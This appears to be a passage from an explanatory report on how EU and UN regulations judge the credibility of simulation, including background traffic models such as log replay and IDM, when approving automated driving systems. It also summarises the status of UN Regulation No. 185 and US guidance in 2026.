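Simulation can support an approval but cannot be its only basis. The authority must also carry out or witness physical tests, including lane changes, cut-ins and following a car that brakes hard. Manufacturers that use simulation must show that it is credible. Under the regulation, credibility depends on what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether the code is sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and roads in question.

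The regulation also defines open and closed loop differently from the research benchmarks. In open-loop testing, the virtual environment does not respond to the system under test; recorded traffic is the regulation's example. In closed-loop testing, simulated objects respond, for instance through a traffic model. A log replay test in which the ego vehicle moves freely is closed-loop in nuPlan but open-loop under this definition. A manufacturer that reports "closed-loop" results therefore needs to state whether the other cars could react.

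The credibility requirements cover any simulation model used to validate a driving system, including traffic models. The table applies four of the requirements to the two common kinds of background traffic. The examples do not come from the regulation.

| Requirement | Log replay | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Justify assumptions and state the limits they create | Others never respond, so results hold only near the recorded drive | Others are always attentive but notice only what is in their path |
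| Document how parameters were fitted | No driver parameters to fit | Give the time gap, braking and other values, and the data behind them |
| Show that validation data cover the intended use | Compare with drives in which the tested car behaved differently | Include cut-ins and emergencies as well as ordinary following |
| Report the variation in random models and make runs repeatable | Not needed, because the traffic is fixed | Needed if the model adds random behaviour |

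The assessment defines an "envelope", the range of uses for which the simulation counts as credible. For example, a manufacturer might use replay to test whether its software recognises a red light but not whether it merges safely. The regulation also requires tests to confirm cooperative behaviour, such as merging in dense traffic, and replay is unsuitable for these.

Whether a model needs a full assessment depends on how seriously an error could harm people and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. A traffic model that determines whether a simulated collision happens would be hard to exempt under these criteria.

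Under the regulation, manufacturers must also support their assumptions about scenarios with evidence such as recorded driving and accident research, and should not limit critical scenarios to values already seen in databases. A library of logs alone would therefore be a weak basis for approval, however accurately a simulator replayed it.

### The UN rules in late 2026

The United Nations is extending this approach beyond Europe. Its vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

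The two texts are UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which also suits countries with other systems. Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object within the six months allowed by a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

In a session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on a company's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with pass marks. The quality of the company's own simulations therefore matters more, because assessors have fewer standard results to compare them with. Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a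 European Commission proposal to allow virtual confirmatory tests too, provided they stay within what the simulation can credibly do.

Regulators are still working out the details. According to documents on GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 the Commission presented a list of testing and credibility provisions that need more work in a second phase, and Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment. A separate workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones did not settle how to set credibility levels or how large a safety margin to add for uncertainty, also according to GlobalAutoRegs. For traffic models, that margin would have to cover uncertainty about how people react as well as errors in the physics.

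The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has since begun to update its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on advanced testing and validation methods. It is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.
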